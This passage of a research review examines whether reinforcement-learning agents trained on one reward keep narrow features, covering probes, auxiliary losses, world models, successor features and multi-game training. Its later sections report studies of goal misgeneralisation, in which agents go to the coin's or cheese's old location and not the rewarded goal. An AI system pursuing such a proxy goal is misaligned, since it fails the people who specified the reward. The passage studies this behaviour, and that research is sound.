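In practice, they estimate the best returns by training in the new scenes. They first train only a new head on the frozen encoder, then train the encoder as well. This is frozen transfer, except that the scene changes instead of the reward.

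In one of their examples, a PPO agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach its goal in a small maze. The door can be at the north end of a wall, in the centre or at the south end. During training, the key and door are red, green or blue, and each colour always goes with one location. The agent can learn to look for the door, or it can memorise one route for each colour. In the test, the key and door are always grey.

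The researchers altered what some agents saw, to force them towards one solution. One agent saw every key and door as grey. Another saw false doors of the same colour as the real one, so that only the colour revealed the right route. The table gives each agent's loss in the test mazes, out of a maximum of 1.

| What the agent saw | Total loss | Recoverable with a new head | Requires a new encoder |
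|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| No colours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours, but also false doors | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The agent that saw false doors had under-specific features, but only because the researchers hid information it needed. The agent that saw everything is a fairer test of what reward training does. A new head recovered most of the performance it had lost, so its features usually still contained enough information to solve the grey mazes. But results varied widely between runs, and some encoders may have lost the door's location.

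Pong gave a clearer result. Hüyük and colleagues made the game deterministic and added a bar showing how many frames had passed, so an agent could win by memorising the right move for each frame. They also added decorative images beside the game. An agent that saw both the bar and the images lost 0.66 when the game began from new positions, but a new head recovered all but 0.003 of the loss. The features still held what the agent needed to play properly, even though its policy depended on details that were no longer reliable.

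Making the encoder smaller did not solve the problem. In the maze, the researchers reduced the number of features from 64, expecting the agent to drop irrelevant details. The loss due to the head fell, but the encoder kept the colours in place of more useful facts, and the total loss did not improve. A tight limit forces an encoder to leave out some information, but it doesn't make the encoder keep the door rather than its colour when both predict the reward.

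### Simulated humanoids trained on one reward or several

Robot tasks test the claim in another way, because the same body can stand, walk, run or crawl. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used eight tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They trained one group of agents on a single task's reward for a million steps. A second group also acted to earn only one reward, but half of its updates used the rewards the other tasks would have given for the same recorded movements. These agents received an extra input indicating which reward applied.

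The researchers then fine-tuned each agent on another task for up to 500,000 steps. They left out transfers between climbing stairs and crossing a sloping surface because those tasks use the same reward formula. This left 54 pairs of tasks with different rewards, and they ran each pair ten times.

Agents that had also learned from other rewards did better on 74 per cent of the pairs. The average improvement was modest, with a 5 per cent larger area under the learning curve.

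Even this modest gain may not come from broader features. The second group had already practised the new task's reward on recorded movements, and fine-tuning changed the policy and value networks as well as any features inside them. The agents also received only readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions and speeds. Nearly all of these readings matter for any kind of movement, so a network trained on a single reward had little to discard. The comparison doesn't test whether an agent with a camera would have ignored objects in the room.

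In a separate test on simulated walking robots, Nauman and colleagues scored agents throughout training on rewards the agents had not been pursuing. Agents trained on one reward averaged 240, and agents that had also learned from other rewards averaged 633. But the single-reward agents had no input indicating that the reward had changed, so they would have kept following the old policy whatever their features contained.

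### What robot encoders keep from camera images

Images contain much more that a robot can safely ignore. *Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022) compares encoders trained to predict actions or values with encoders trained on images alone, in simulated scenes with distracting background videos. It uses one probe to predict the robot's joint positions and another to identify the video.

The probe predicted the joints more accurately from the encoders trained on actions or values, but it could not confidently identify which video was playing. With the image-only encoders, it identified the video perfectly. This roughly fits the claim about narrow features, since training on the task kept information about the body and filtered out a background irrelevant to the task. However, some of these encoders learned by imitating actions, so the result is not purely about reward. A comparison with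 an untrained encoder would help show how much information training had removed about the video.

*Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) found much less dependence on the particular reward. Agents learned to find different sets of target objects in simulated surroundings. The visual features of agents with different targets differed no more than those of agents that had the same targets but started from different random weights. Features learned for one set of targets also sped up learning of the other set.

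These results are compatible with the background-video experiment. An agent looking for any object has to find its way around walls and furniture, so two sets of targets may require most of the same features. The background video, by contrast, was useless for every task in its experiment. Two similar encoders may both contain a fact that neither reward required, or both lack it.

Many newer robot systems are a poor test of the claim because they did not learn their features from a single reward. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and usually learn by imitating recorded actions. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trains probes on the frozen features of such models to predict whether an attempt will succeed, but the models did not learn anything the probes find from a reward for success.

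Researchers sometimes add reinforcement learning after the initial training of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes to compare one such model, π0.5, before and after it. The results suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen or weaken activity along directions related to the task. If so, a reward added late in training may mostly adjust features the model already has. The probes predict success or failure, so they do not show what happens to information that the reward never depended on.

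### Which kinds of variety help?

The effect of varied scenes depends on how a fact varies in relation to the reward. The earlier model of the lamp has two weights, u in the encoder and w in the head. With a constant b added, its value estimate is b + w·u when the lamp is on and b − w·u when it is off.

If the lamp is on in every training level, training fixes only the sum b + w·u, so the network can assign part of the value to the lamp. Its estimate will then be wrong by 2w·u in the first room where the lamp is off. If the lamp is on in a random half of the levels, training drives w·u to zero, as before. The background videos were similarly irrelevant to the robot's task, and the encoders trained on actions or values filtered them out.

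If the lamp is on only when the goal is close, it predicts the reward, and the network may use it instead of the goal's position. The door colours in the maze and the walls beside the coin predict the reward in the same way. More levels of the same kind would not remove these shortcuts. Only levels where the cue and the goal are separated, such as mazes with a red door at the south end, would give the agent a reason to distinguish the cue from the goal.

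Generated levels can therefore broaden an agent's features to cover the objects and arrangements that affect its return. They don't create an incentive to represent an object that never affects return, and when such an object varies at random, training on these levels may cause the network to filter it out. None of these studies tested this directly by placing an unrewarded object in generated levels, increasing the number of levels, and probing for the object in both trained and untrained encoders.

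## Does training on more than one objective widen the features?

If learning from a single reward makes features narrow, adding a second objective should widen them, provided the network, environment and data stay the same. Few experiments hold all three fixed. The maze study by Wang and colleagues came close, and found that adding auxiliary losses sometimes made frozen features more useful for other goals and sometimes less. Other researchers have added predictions, rewards or new games, but they usually changed something else as well.

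### Adding a prediction

An auxiliary loss trains the encoder to support a second output besides values or actions:

total loss = reward loss + λ · auxiliary loss

If λ is 0, the network learns from reward alone. If λ is positive, errors in the second output also adjust the encoder's weights.

In the two-weight model of the lamp, with u in the encoder and w in the value head, training on the reward can remove the lamp from the encoder's features by shrinking u to zero. Suppose we add a second head, with weight v, that predicts whether the lamp will be on in the next screen. Its prediction is right when v·u = 1. Both errors can be zero only if w is zero and u is nonzero, so the encoder has to represent the lamp.

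An auxiliary loss preserves only the information that its output depends on. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes two common designs. SAC+AE trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the features. In principle this covers everything on the screen, but an object of a few pixels adds little to the error. CURL uses a *contrastive* loss, which draws the features of matching samples together and pushes those of other samples apart. An encoder can do this well using any details that distinguish the samples, so it may leave out other details.

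Some auxiliary losses are very closely related to the reward. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) compares two versions of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, on Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. The ordinary version learned to predict only policies, values and rewards. The other also learned to predict the winner and the players' ranking. It played worse than the ordinary version at first, but later won up to 75.3 per cent of the games between them. Haile thinks the extra predictions plausibly made the features keep information about hidden cards and opponents. But the second version also received the players' identities as input, so the predictions may not account for the whole gain.

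An auxiliary loss can also change how the agent behaves, and therefore the data its encoder learns from. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) reduced the features of simulated robots from 256 dimensions to two and plotted them over single episodes. In some tasks, the plots for robots trained with auxiliary losses looked very different from those for robots trained on reward alone, but the robots also moved differently. In an object-finding task, the plots had much the same shape, although the robots with auxiliary losses found the object faster.

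### What the IRIS and DIAMOND world models encode

Some agents learn to predict their environment with a separate network, usually called a *world model*. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, a world model for Atari games. Its autoencoder compresses each screen into a few codes and learns to rebuild the screen from them. A transformer then predicts the next screen's codes, the reward and whether the game will end. DIAMOND, another Atari world model, generates each new screen by removing noise from an image.

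*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* trained linear probes on both models, using 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong. The probes predicted positions and scores as quantities, and the study graded them by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The table gives the results for Breakout, using the best layer of each model.

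| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Probes could not find the ball in the raw pixels but could find it in both world models, and they located it even better in Pong, with R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. This is much more informative than the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, which a probe can read directly from the pixels. The random network is a surprisingly poor baseline. It scored below zero even on the paddle, whereas the untrained encoders that Anand and colleagues probed usually kept some readable information, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the world models and the random network comes from training.

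Predicting the future added little to what probes could read about the ball. Probes of IRIS's autoencoder, which only has to rebuild the current screen, recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for probes of its transformer. In one of DIAMOND's late layers, a linear probe for the same position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the information was present but the linear probe could not read it.

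The study also pushed the activations in one of IRIS's layers along each probe's direction. Larger pushes changed the predicted next screen more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is weaker evidence than the interventions on the Sokoban agent, because a large enough push in almost any direction would change the output, and the study did not try random directions. It also measured how much the prediction changed, but not whether the ball appeared where the push should have moved it.

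In another test, the study replaced each of the 16 codes for a Breakout screen in turn. Replacing the code for the region with the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. A model that has to draw the next screen can't ignore the score display, although a player can. Micheli and colleagues also found that IRIS's predicted scoreboard in Pong changed correctly after a point.

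We can't compare these results directly with the F1 of 0.09 that Anand and colleagues found for their PPO agent in Pong. Their F1 score credits only predictions of the exact byte, while R² also gives credit for close ones. The networks also differ in size, design and training data. Most importantly, the IRIS probes did not examine the features used to choose its actions. IRIS's policy is a separate network that takes the reconstructed screens as input and is trained on predicted rewards. The policy's features could be as narrow as those of any other agent trained on reward, even though the world model encodes the ball and the score. A fair test would train one encoder with and without the prediction loss and run the same probe on both.

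### Successor features

An agent can also learn about several rewards in the same environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate what the agent will encounter from how much each thing is worth. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features φ of that step:

r = φ₁·w₁ + φ₂·w₂ + …

The value of an action is then a weighted sum with the same weights:

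Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a)·w₁ + ψ₂(s, a)·w₂ + …

Here ψ₁ is the discounted total of φ₁ that the agent will collect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. These totals are the *successor features*. The agent can learn each one as it would learn a value function, with the corresponding feature in place of the reward.

For example, suppose an agent stands in a corridor with food one step to the left and a single drink of water one step to the right. The episode ends when it eats. Let φ₁ be 1 when the agent eats and φ₂ be 1 when it drinks, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent has learned from a reward for food alone, so its policy is always to head for the food. If it moves left, it eats at once, and ψ is (1, 0). If it moves right and then follows its policy, it drinks on the first step, comes back on the second and eats on the third, so ψ is (0.81, 1).

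With the original weights, (1, 0), moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0.81. If a drink is now worth 0.5, the weights become (1, 0.5). Moving left is still worth 1, but moving right is worth 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31. The agent can switch to moving right without new training.

These values are for an agent that returns to its old policy after the first move. An agent that has stored successor features for several policies can evaluate all of them under the new reward and take the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, apart from a loss of up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the value estimates. With γ at 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, that loss is at most 0.2.

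A network that learned only the value of food could ignore the water, but one that learns ψ₂ has to predict when the agent will drink. How broad the features become depends on φ. If φ contains only the food reward, ψ is the ordinary value function. Even if φ contains both food and water, no weighting of the two can express a reward for switching on the lamp.

### One representation for every reward?

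The agent learns *forward-backward representations* from recorded behaviour, before it knows any reward, so nobody has to choose φ by hand. The method starts from the *successor measure* M, the probability of finding the agent at each future state and action, with nearer times counting for more. If we know M for a policy, we can calculate the policy's value under any reward by averaging that reward over future states and actions, weighted by M.

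A full table of M would be enormous, so the method approximates it by multiplying two shorter lists of numbers:

M(future pair | s, a) / ρ(future pair) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(future pair)

A pair is a state and an action, ρ is how often it occurs in the data, and z is a list of numbers that selects a policy. When given a reward, the agent computes z by multiplying B by the reward for each recorded pair and averaging the results. It then takes the action that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z.

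*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that F and B need at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions to represent M exactly. For the small room with the lamp and the vase, that means 36 × 4 = 144 numbers, although an agent that only has to reach the goal needs to separate just nine squares to know the value of every action. With fewer numbers, the errors in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In environments with continuous states and actions, no finite list is long enough, so a practical version has to leave something out.

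The method may also fail to converge. F determines the policy, the policy determines M, and F has to fit M, so the target changes as F learns. The usual proof that value learning converges does not apply, though the method could still converge. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on a problem with three states and three actions, its estimate of M/ρ still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

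Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, keeps the policy fixed while it learns M, then improves that policy once. In the same small problem, its errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. On tests with new rewards and no further training, it raised the average score from 246 to 645 for a four-legged simulated robot and from 271 to 378 for a running one. It scored slightly lower on a walking robot, at 379 against 400. A single improvement may not be enough when the best policy is far from the recorded behaviour.

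The recorded data also matter. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that forward-backward methods overestimate the value of actions missing from their data, and that their estimates rose as the data became scarcer and less varied. The agents misidentified both their state and the task when observations were noisy.

These experiments and the HumanoidBench comparison, in which practising other rewards gave a modest gain, measure how well agents perform, not which facts a probe could read from their features. But the result about dimensions bears directly on width. An encoder that has to serve every reward must keep all states distinct, including the many that an encoder serving a single reward could merge.

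### Training on many games

In an early attempt to learn from many Atari games at once, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic: Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate DQN expert for each game, then trained one network to imitate all the experts' choices. A network the same size as one expert came close to the experts' performance in seven of eight games.

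To test transfer, the Actor-Mimic paper trained a larger network on 13 games and used its weights to start a DQN agent on each of seven new ones. The table compares these agents' test scores with those of DQN agents of the same design that started from random weights. The transfer scores are for the version of Actor-Mimic that imitated only the experts' actions.

| New game | Frames of training | Random start | Actor-Mimic start |
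|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 million | 29 | 216 |
| Star Gunner | 7 million | 3,286 | 31,588 |
| Video Pinball | 10 million | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Gopher | 10 million | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| Robotank | 10 million | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Pretraining clearly sped up learning in the first three games. It made little lasting difference in Krull, Road Runner and Gopher, and it slowed learning in Robotank, which, unlike any of the training games, shows a first-person view.

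A second version also learned to reproduce the experts' internal features. If it did this perfectly, its own features would contain all the information in theirs. It learned Star Gunner much faster than the first version but did worse in Breakout and Video Pinball, so keeping more of the experts' information did not reliably help.

Parisotto and colleagues suggest that Breakout and Video Pinball benefited from pretraining on Pong, which also involves hitting a ball with a paddle. If so, pretraining on Pong alone might have worked nearly as well. They did not test this, so their results don't show what the other 12 training games contributed.

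Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a much larger network, with 200 million parameters, on recorded play from 41 Atari games and held out five others. The network learned to predict the next return, action and reward in each recording. When playing, it first chose a high but plausible return and then an action to go with it. Averaged over the middle half of its scores on the 41 games, it reached 126 per cent of human performance, though agents trained on a single game did better.

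Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the recorded data for each held-out game. It did better than every other method they tried, and every pretrained network beat an agent trained from scratch on the same small sample. Networks pretrained only to predict or distinguish states transferred less well than the one that predicted returns, actions and rewards. The team concludes that learning about states alone is not enough for good transfer.

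This is promising evidence that training on many games helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of objectives. The agent that learned from scratch used a different algorithm and network, and no version of the transformer learned from just one game. The larger collection also supplied many more images and situations. As with other fine-tuning results, a gain could come from broader features, the policy, or easier learning.

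Later systems, such as forward-backward methods, do more of their learning before any reward arrives. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities and conditions they want in an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. One is acquiring knowledge before any reward makes it useful, then using it when a reward does. They say existing methods may meet some of the ten individually, but they know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets them all.

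### What competence at many goals implies

There is also a mathematical argument that an agent needs broad knowledge if it can pursue enough different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of such an agent's environment from its choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The room with the vase does not meet this last condition if nobody can mend the vase once it is broken. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as an input, and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times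 the highest possible.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Agents that succeed more often or manage longer sequences must contain more accurate models. Rare events are an exception, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a tiny probability.

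The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a faulty switch turns the lamp on 35 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to choose between two goals. Both require pressing the switch 20 times, from the same starting state each time, but one requires the lamp to turn on at most k times and the other more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent bets on more than k when k is small and on at most k when k is large. It should change its bet when k is near 7, and dividing 7 by 20 recovers the probability of 0.35. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

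The proof needs only a small set of such goals for each probability, and the method can work even when the agent fails some goals completely. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. But they also prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals on its next step, its policy need not provide any information about the transition probabilities.

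Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result, for δ below one half, to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. But the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The result might also be false under time pressure. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents perform well on average over a range of tasks, and proves that agents with incomplete observations need a memory that tracks what they can't see.

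The theorem doesn't establish how much of the environment an agent with one goal must represent. If an agent only ever heads for the corner of the room, none of its choices depend on the lamp, so they are compatible with any probability that the switch works. Its network could still contain information about the switch. A single reward can depend on many intermediate steps, and the Sokoban agent, which learned from a single reward, had features that contained plans for its own future moves.

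Even for an agent with many goals, the theorem is about the whole policy, not the features computed from one screen. The goal is an input, so the network could represent the lamp only when the goal involves it. The information might also be spread through the weights in a form that no linear probe could read. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that an agent plans with its model.

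## Which features of a rewarded goal does an agent come to pursue?

Suppose an agent earns its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. It may have learned to head for yellow things, for diagonal lines, or only for things that are both. We can't tell which from its training, because every object it was rewarded for reaching was both yellow and a diagonal line. To find out, we have to separate the two features, for instance by putting a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze. If the agent reliably steers towards the gem, we can say it *pursues* yellow, using the word only to describe where the agent goes.

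What an agent pursues is partial evidence of what its network encodes. An agent can't reliably choose yellow objects over red ones unless its network encodes the difference between the two colours. But if an agent ignores shape, its network may not encode shape, or it may encode shape without using it. A narrow representation would explain the agent's behaviour only if the network doesn't encode shape.

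### Four tests that separate features

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran four such tests on PPO agents in modified Procgen games. They typically trained the agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end | The coin is in a random place | Usually ran on to the right end |
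| First maze | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Second maze | The goal is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

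The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes, but they often missed the reward. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else.

Their formal definition compares how well an agent's path is explained by the agent heading for some goal and by it following a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. They tried this on artificial paths in a grid. The method gave the goal-directed explanation a probability of 99.99 per cent for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 6.7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

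In CoinRun, the share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent running to the right often hits it by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

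Langosco and colleagues also tested the CoinRun agent's value function on 950 images. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, so its policy was to go right rather than to stay where the estimated value was highest.

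The policy and the value function shared a convolutional encoder. Information about the wall must have passed through it to affect the value estimate, yet the policy did not stop at the wall. A feature can therefore be present in a network, and even raise its value estimate, without the agent pursuing it.

Missing features can't easily explain the agent's behavior in keys and chests either, because it had learned to detect keys but not when to stop collecting them. The reward came only from opening chests, and each chest used up a key, so the agent had to find both kinds of object during training. When keys became plentiful, it collected more than it could use. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

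### Colour or shape?

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for the yellow gem seen in the second maze, but found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The paper attributes this to the colour channel through which the network happens to detect its goal. The result of the second maze therefore may not mean that agents generally learn colours more readily than shapes.

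A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so a network could find every yellow line during training by using either channel. Against a dark background, a network that uses the green channel would respond to a yellow gem but not to a red line. A network that uses the red channel would respond to both, so its choice between them could depend on shape.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their PPO agents saw images of 8 by 8 mazes and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black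 goal for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

For the tests, Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Under this system, the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the object with the higher score was the more popular one 89.73 per cent of the time. This average covers all 298 agents in the study, including those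 trained with an unrewarded object in the maze.

Agents usually pursued a goal's shape more than its colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, although one trained on a red diamond pursued red more than diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The walls were also black, so agents could not tell a black goal from a wall by colour alone, and those trained on black goals pursued the goals' shapes instead.

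Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Its network must therefore still have distinguished diamonds from other shapes, even though diamonds had been irrelevant to the reward for 3 million steps. If training discards irrelevant features, it did not do so quickly here.

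An existing preference could also prevent a new one from forming. Agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross did. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

Each combination of goals had only one training run, and the random seed affected how agents behaved in the yellow-line maze. This is a reason for caution about any single agent, though averages over many agents are more reliable. Every agent used the same type of network, and the preference for shape may be specific to that type and to these images.

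### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on, without examining its network. The model gives each feature a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' values. The probability of reaching an object when it is the only one in the maze is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The model simulates training by gradually changing the feature values to increase

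p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

The term h(p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and it keeps p below 1, since real agents sometimes fail. A goal's value, v, stops increasing when it reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698. At that value, the agent reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time.

Training on one object also changes the value of others. If training on goal g runs until its value levels off, the new value of any feature or object x is

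new v(x) = old v(x) + (1/τ − old v(g)) · K(x, g) / K(g, g)

K measures how strongly training on one feature affects another. For objects, K is the sum of the entries for every pairing of their features. The fitted values include 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself, and −0.414 for red with cross.

For an agent trained only on a red cross, K(g, g) is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57. If all values start at zero, red gains 1.43 × (4.516 − 0.414) / 12.57, or about 0.47, and cross gains about 0.97. The same calculation for an agent that first trains on a red diamond gives the following values.

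| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After the first stage, the red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so it needs to gain only 0.83 instead of 1.43. Red and cross share this smaller gain. Red becomes more valuable than before, cross ends up much less valuable than it would have been without the first stage, and diamond keeps nearly all its value. The model predicts that this agent will slightly prefer the old goal, the red diamond (1.67), to the red cross (1.43). The fitted model starts with slightly negative values, which makes the contrast larger.

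Brown and Young compare the model to the Rescorla–Wagner theory of animal learning. In that theory, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise.

The model's error, measured as the distance between its predicted choices and the observed ones, was 0.151. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and a version of the model that used only the last training stage gave 0.204. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance.

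The model describes the agents' preferences, not which features their networks represent. Brown and Young did not probe the networks, so a low value for cross doesn't show whether a network can recognise a cross.

### Is the ignored feature missing or unused?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the agents that had learned to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the agent, placing the cheese at random within a region at the top right of the maze and varying the region's size between versions. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the version with a 5-by-5-square region.

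They tested the agent in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner or to the square where the paths divided.

About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16 by 16 grid of activations, whose positions roughly correspond to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

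Changing just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze. The change worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, where the agent also often ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

This agent could therefore ignore the cheese even though its network encoded the cheese's location. A representation too narrow to include the cheese does not explain the failure.

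*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network's last convolutional layer and suggests where the information loses its influence. Some channels in that layer appear to encode directions such as "go up" or "go right". When the "go right" channel was highly active at a dividing square, the cheese was to the right in 98 per cent of mazes like those in training, but only 33 per cent of other mazes. In most of the rest, the path to the right led to the corner. The agent nearly always went right in both cases.

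In the same study, switching off the "go up" channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. This shows that the channel affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent was using information about the cheese, because an agent that goes up less often would be more likely to reach the bottom corner anyway.

Encoding the cheese's location was useful to the 5 by 5 network because the cheese's exact position varied during training. When the cheese is always in the corner, an agent can earn the full reward without detecting it. The networks trained with regions of one square or 2 by 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top right. Mini and colleagues did not analyse these two networks, so we don't know whether their features encoded the cheese's location. Analysing them would better test whether narrow features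 cause goal misgeneralisation.

The evidence from CoinRun, where the coin's position relative to the end of the level also never varied, is mixed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helper policies to decide at each step whether a standard CoinRun agent should act or hand over to an expert. Both helpers trained on levels with randomly placed coins. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the features in the standard agent's second-to-last layer.

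The helper that used the screen as input called the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that used the agent's features called the expert on 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one. This second helper tended to call the expert near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture whether there is a coin.

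This is indirect evidence, because the second helper was rewarded for getting the coin, not for detecting it. Asking for help near ledges worked well enough that the helper may have gained little by learning anything else. The coin might also be readable in an earlier layer. The network Hilton and colleagues studied had a coin detector in a middle layer, yet that agent also ran past coins in unfamiliar places. Its detector may not have worked well there. A similar analysis of levels with moved coins found features that responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, but none that responded to coins in every setting.

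Researchers who probe directly for the coin should use levels where it is in unusual places, and test several layers of both trained and untrained networks. If the probe detects the coin, editing the activations can show whether the policy uses that information. Researchers could also freeze the encoder and train a new head to reach moved coins. Hüyük and colleagues did something similar in a maze with coloured doors and found that the old head caused most of the failure.

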